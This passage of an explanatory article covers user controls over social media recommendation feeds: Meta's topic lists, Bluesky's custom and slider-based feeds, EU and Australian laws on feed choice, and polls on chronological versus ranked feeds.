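If the two groups were otherwise alike, these figures divide users into three parts. Just under 1% cared enough about hiding the counts to change the setting, and 65% cared enough about seeing them to change it. The remaining 34% or so kept whichever default Meta gave them. That is a large share, but nearly twice as many users changed a default they didn't like.

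Low use of a control doesn't prove that people are too lazy to use it, since some are content with the default, some don't know the control exists, and some have tried it and noticed no difference. Usage figures can't separate these groups, but experiments that make the control more prominent help. Platforms have tried introducing controls at sign-up, prompting people during a session, and putting the control on every item. One platform found that such changes could increase use as much as tenfold. If 2% of people used a control, a tenfold increase would still leave 80% with the default.

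### Topic lists and written requests

In 2026 Meta expanded the controls in its apps that require more than pressing a button. Instagram's Your Algorithm lists the subjects the system has inferred from a user's activity, and the user can add or remove subjects. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that Adam Mosseri said in June the company was working on easier ways to reach the list, such as dragging down the home screen or opening it from a prompt between Reels, but warned that "some might not work". Hutchinson noted that the experiments left out some of the changes users most often request.

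Threads, Meta's text app, introduced a tool called Dear Algo in February and added Your Algo in June (Ammon News, *Social media’s next evolution*). Facebook updated its own version of Your Algorithm in October. Facebook users can now edit their list of topics or type a request to a chatbot in plain language (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). The controls cover the main feed and Reels, and Facebook promises the feed will respond immediately.

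Facebook is also adding follow-up questions. When someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", the app may ask what they liked or disliked about the post. This deals with the ambiguity in YouTube's button, because viewers can explain that they are tired of one presenter but still want videos about cryptocurrency. Staff at the workshop thought an AI assistant might help people express needs too varied for a fixed menu, but doubted that users who ignore a simple button would write whole sentences. Facebook's question comes at a good moment, because someone who has just rejected a post already has a complaint and may find it easier to write a few words about it than to describe an ideal feed.

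It is still unclear how much these controls change a feed. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, examined the five platforms most popular with American teenagers: YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook. Moy found nine common kinds of control but no standard set, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* (2026). Moy listed the controls but didn't test their effects. Little is also known about how the platforms label content. A teenager who removes "dieting" from a list can't tell whether the platform files a "what I eat in a day" video under dieting, cooking or daily life.

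Even when a topic list works perfectly, the platform still ranks the videos within each topic by predicted engagement. Suppose a user removes celebrity gossip and adds woodworking. One woodworking video is a patient demonstration of a joint, and the user has a 0.04 chance of liking it and a 0.30 chance of watching it to the end. In another, a chisel flies off a lathe, and the chances are 0.06 and 0.70. If both actions have a weight of 1, the demonstration scores 0.34 and the accident scores 0.76, so the platform ranks the accident higher.

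Ammon News points out that platforms also see these controls as a way to raise engagement, by showing people what they are most likely to consume. The controls can still improve a feed, even if the platform's formula stays the same, by providing better information about the user's interests. On Instagram Reels, viewers responded better to videos that matched their declared interests, although they spent less time on each. But this information can't correct the feed when a user's behaviour conflicts with their judgement about videos on the same subject.

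### Feeds that other people run

Bluesky gives users the most control because anyone can write a ranking system for it and share it. Knight Lab's *Bluesky* reports more than 100,000 feeds built by users. Making one used to require programming, but The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026) describes an app, built on Anthropic's Claude, that creates a feed from a description in ordinary language. The app was open only to invited users when it launched in March.

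These feeds can still use engagement. Willison (2026) reports that about 72,000 people use one called For You, which a developer runs from a gaming PC in a living room. It uses collaborative filtering, as GroupLens did in 1994, but with likes instead of ratings. Its users could have picked a feed that ignores behaviour, but they picked one that learns from it, under rules set by a developer who sells no advertising alongside the posts.

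MySky, another Bluesky feed, lets users adjust the ranking itself. Jonathan Stray, who also led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University introduced it to a wider audience in September 2026. The settings follow the usual stages of a recommender system. In the panel shown in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026), 30% of the feed's material comes from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked before, and 25% from popular posts. Raising one share lowers the others, so the user must set priorities. Another slider sets how far back the feed looks, from a few hours to a week.

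MySky then scores each post for how likely the user is to engage with it and for how constructive it is. The two scores have equal weights unless the user changes them. AT Protocol's *MySky* defines "constructive" as covering qualities such as reasoned argument, curiosity and respect. Posts don't have to be polite to qualify, and *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) stresses that they can express anger and strong disagreement.

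Suppose a sarcastic attack on a politician scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, while a teacher's account of a difficult classroom debate scores 0.5 and 0.7. If both weights are 0.5, the attack gets 0.55 and the teacher's post gets 0.60, so the teacher's post comes first. If a user lowers the weight on constructiveness to 0.1, the attack gets 0.47 and the teacher's post gets 0.32, so the attack comes first. X and Facebook make this decision for everyone when they set their weights.

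The makers still decide what the sliders measure. Constructiveness is a quality metric, so a post's score doesn't depend on who is reading. A user who disagrees with the makers' idea of a constructive post can only give the whole score less weight. DiResta and Kramer acknowledge this in their article, writing that "there is no value-free algorithm". MySky plans to add a model that scores posts against a description in the user's own words, which would let users set the standard as well as its weight. AT Protocol listed this as "coming soon" in September.

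MySky also has a panel that shows where each post came from and why it was ranked where it was. Explanations like this may make the sliders easier to use, because a user who can see that a dull post came from the "popular" source knows which slider to move. Cunningham and colleagues found no strong public evidence on whether explanations keep people on a platform, though one company reported that telling users which of their acquaintances had clicked on an item raised engagement and retention.

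In *GreenEarth is now MySky*, Stray (2026) put MySky's daily users at over 60,000. Bluesky's mobile app had about 3 million daily users in July, according to the Similarweb estimate in The Desk's *Bluesky experiences cooling period after catering to progressive viewpoints* (2026), so MySky reaches roughly 2% of them. That is respectable for a research project, but about the same share of users use controls on other platforms, and Bluesky's users probably care about algorithms more than most. The MySky figure also includes people who open the feed but have never moved a slider.

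Such a feed is expensive to run if it analyses the content of posts. AT Protocol puts the cost of the full MySky system at thousands of dollars a month because it has to process every new post on the network. The For You feed can run on one home computer, partly because it only tracks likes. Large platforms don't give outsiders this kind of access, so a third-party feed for Instagram or TikTok would need either the company's cooperation or a law requiring access.

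### A legal right to a different feed

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since 2023. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main factors in their recommendations and how users can change them. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to switch between them easily from where they see the recommendations. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to work out things such as someone's interests.

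A feed without profiling needn't be chronological. A platform could show everyone in a country the same popular videos, ranked by how many people finished them, without using a personal profile of the viewer. Tech Policy Press' *The Case for Mandating Finer-Grained Control Over Social Media Algorithms* criticizes a wider group of laws and bills for the same reason. These laws and bills give users a feed that doesn't use their likes, location or history, but the platform still designs the feed, which may still be algorithmic. Someone who wants a personal feed with different priorities gets nothing from this right.

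The law also does not specify which feed must be the default, and an option is of little use if the app keeps resetting it. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over this. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a simple way to choose a feed without profiling, and to keep that choice when they reopened the app. Meta said it would appeal.

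Australia has written a similar idea into law with the Digital Duty of Care Act, which Parliament passed on November 25, 2026, by 97 votes to 43, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Avustralya'da dijital güvenlik tedbirlerini içeren yasa tasarısı parlamentodan onay aldı*. Platforms would have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed, as The New Indian Express' *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026) reported. People could keep their recommendations or have the accounts they follow appear first every time. This plan is more modest than the move to chronological feeds by default described in early coverage, including Hutchinson's *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (2026).

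GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the second option determines whose posts appear but not their order. A platform could still rank friends' posts by predicted replies, and choosing this feed doesn't by itself limit what data the platform collects. The act lets the communications minister decide which services must offer the choice and how it should work, and the government is still consulting on those rules.

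Nothing changes for Australian users yet. The wider law takes effect after a 12-month transition, around the end of 2027 according to Anadolu Ajansı. A company that breaches the duty of care could then be fined up to A$109.2 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to seek the law's repeal if the opposition wins the 2028 election, so the rules might apply for only a short time.

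Most experts would have preferred users to opt in to algorithmic feeds, according to *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026). The default matters because, judging by Meta's experience with like counts, a third of users might keep whichever one they are given. A notification that makes people choose could avoid much of this problem, as long as they can't dismiss it without choosing. If closing it keeps the recommendations on, people in a hurry will stay with the old default.

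Moehring and colleagues counted more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 35 US states in 2023 and 2024. Minnesota has passed a law that would require platforms to offer accessible controls and limit ranking that ignores them, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*. A model bill from the Knight-Georgetown Institute would go further and require platforms to take all reasonable steps to follow users' expressed preferences. Under that rule, a platform would find it hard to defend a button that cut unwanted recommendations by 11%. Enforcing the rule would require tests like Mozilla's, repeated whenever a platform changed its system.

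### What people say they would choose

YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, 38% prefer chronological feeds and 44% prefer algorithmic ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), which covered the poll, adds that the preference is strongly linked to age.

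Sky TG24 suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and learn to appreciate it. But people may equally become heavy users because they enjoy ranked feeds, or the ranking may be better for people who give it more data. A single poll can't distinguish between these explanations. Someone who spends three hours a day on an app and likes its algorithm may be well served, or may have a habit that a limit on their own use would help them break.

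If everyone with an opinion got the feed they preferred, 64% of users would have a chronological feed, but only 46% of the heaviest users would. The ranked feed would therefore keep a larger share of viewing time than of users, so letting users choose would threaten platforms less than one would expect from the 64% figure.

Platforms have a standard answer to such polls. Hutchinson reports that Meta and others have repeatedly said that people claim to prefer feeds without algorithms, but that engagement always falls when they get them. Both claims are probably true, and they are compatible because someone may want a chronological feed in order to spend less time on it.

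The polls also have a weakness, because they ask people about two flawed kinds of feed. In an earlier survey, YouGov's *Social Media Preferences*, 76% thought it would be good for a platform to show posts in chronological order and 48% said the same of an algorithm based on interests, behaviour and popularity, so at least 24% approved of both. Moehring and colleagues call the choice between today's default feeds and chronological ones a false one, because a chronological feed rewards whoever posts most often, including spammers. They want platforms to offer several recommender systems, including at least one designed for long-term value to the user.

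### What controls ask of the user

The main objection to controls is that they shift work from the platform to the user. Researchers at Princeton built Bonsai, a tool that lets people create their own feeds from scratch. One of the researchers, Manoel Horta Ribeiro, told Schwarz in *What happens when social media users take back control?* that they wanted to see how users cope with the "messiness" of this control. In a trial with 15 Bluesky users, participants found new material and filtered out posts they didn't want, but it took more effort than they were used to. Anyone who uses several platforms would have to repeat that effort on each one.

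Written preferences also go out of date. The woman preparing a bicycle repair class might ask for puncture videos and keep getting them for months after the class, unless she remembers to withdraw the request. A system that tracks her behaviour would detect when she began skipping them. The two sources of information have opposite weaknesses, so it makes sense for a platform to use both and occasionally ask users whether an old request still applies.

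However, a control lets users express preferences that their behaviour doesn't reveal. The student with an exam next week could write "no pranks until Friday", which his viewing history wouldn't show because he has always enjoyed pranks. He can make this request in advance, while he is thinking clearly, but it offers weak protection if he can delete it at midnight and see the feed change at once. Adults who could set their own time limits used social media less, so some people might welcome a setting that takes a day to undo.

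People may also choose a narrower feed than the platform would have given them. Ranking tweets by users' own answers removed many posts from the other political side, and a feed limited to followed accounts makes it harder to discover anyone new. Such a feed doesn't remove the platform's influence either, since people on X kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed. On a platform such as TikTok, where someone can watch for years and follow hardly anyone, a following feed might be almost empty. Moehring and colleagues warn that a rule written for one kind of platform may be impossible to apply to another.

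But how narrow a feed becomes depends on what the user can choose. Young adults who designed news feeds for somebody else included both left-wing and right-wing sources, and a MySky user can take a quarter of their posts from the whole network. A user who can only reject things will end up with less variety, but being able to ask for something unfamiliar as well may give them more.

Many people will never open a settings page, so the feed they start with matters more to them than any setting. Moehring and colleagues therefore want regulators outside the United States to require defaults that serve users' long-term interests. For children, they would apply this rule in the United States too. A platform that doesn't know enough about what benefits a child in the long run would have to start that child on a feed without personalisation.
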